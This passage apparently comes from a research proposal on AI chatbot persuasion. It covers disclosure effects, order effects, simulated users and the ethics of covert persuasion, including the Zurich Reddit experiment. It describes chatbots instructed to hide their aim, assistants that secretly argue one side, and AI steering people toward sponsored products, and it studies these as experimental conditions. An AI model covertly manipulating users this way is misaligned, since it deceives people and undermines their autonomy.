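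Disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions before the conversation, including the instruction to hide its aim, and this roughly halved its effect, from about 13 points to 6.3. Disclosure after the fact may do less. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, AI models steered people towards sponsored books. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning about the sponsorship. Roughly a third kept the book at first, and that share fell by only about 5 percentage points. But someone may want a book however she came across it, so this is weak evidence about moral views.

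Giving disclosure to a random half is important. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), disclosure always came halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, although their attitudes moved as before, and either the disclosure or the passage of time could have lowered the ratings.

A drop after disclosure could also occur because people reject good arguments when they feel tricked. If the drop is as large for strong arguments as for weak ones, resentment is a likely explanation.

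The fourth test uses the neutral assistants from the main experiment. After the two-week ratings, participants discuss the same considerations with the same assistant again, a random half in the original order and the other half in reverse. If people in the reverse-order group moved again towards whichever side came last, that would count against the assistant, because its choice of order could then keep changing their conclusions.

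This test can also reveal individual order effects that cancel out in the averages. Researchers take each person's change between the rating after the first conversation and the rating after the second, and average the squares of these changes within each half:

typical individual order effect = √(average squared change with reversed order − average squared change with repeated order)

Suppose the averages are 225 and 144. The typical individual effect is then √(225 − 144), or 9 points, even if the average order gap is zero. People will remember some of the first conversation, so the true effect on someone new to the question could be larger.

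### Objections

A real assistant chooses what to raise, but the assistants in this experiment work through a list that a panel has approved. The fixed list is needed to measure the effect of order, because otherwise changing the order would also change the content. But it probably makes the gap between assistants look too small. To test this, another 860 people could talk to the same two models without a list. If the gap grew from 3 points to 10, most of it would come from what each model chose to raise.

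AI models playing users would be far cheaper than human participants, and simulations with them are useful for checking in advance that the assistant covers all eight considerations. But they can't replace people, because an AI model may respond to an argument differently than a person would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated changes of opinion with those of matched human participants. The simulated changes were close to the human ones only when the simulations started from realistic initial positions, and they got steadily worse as those positions moved away from the human ones. Simulations would therefore be a poor way to measure how much a person's starting view matters.

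Measuring values can also change them. Someone who has just typed "70" may defend that number for the rest of the conversation, which would make her starting point seem to matter more than it does. To check this, the researchers could skip the first rating for a random fifth of the conversation group. If those people have a larger order gap, the first rating was making the other participants stick to their starting answers. The wording and timing of the rating may matter less. *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference between people who rated their belief before explaining their evidence and people who rated it afterwards, although it could have missed a moderate one.

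The most serious objection is to the assistants that secretly take sides. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written messages in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling the forum's users about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports criticism of the lack of informed consent. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university said the team would not publish its results and the university's ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

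The proposed experiment can avoid the worst of this. Participants would agree beforehand to talk to an AI system that might argue for only one side, and to learn its purpose only afterward. The assistants would make no false claims, even in the weak versions, and nobody would make a real donation. At the end, every participant would see the assistant's instructions and the considerations it left out, and could withdraw their data.

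These safeguards limit what the experiment can show. People who expect a one-sided assistant may be more on their guard than ordinary users, so the experiment could underestimate how much such an assistant influences people. And because the researchers correct the one-sided conversations the same day, they can't find out whether the effects would have lasted two weeks. Teng and colleagues did follow people for that long after covert persuasion, but their study covered only isolated acts. If the researchers here waited two weeks, a participant who changed her mind about what to do with a tenth of her income might act on it before they told her what the assistant had left out.
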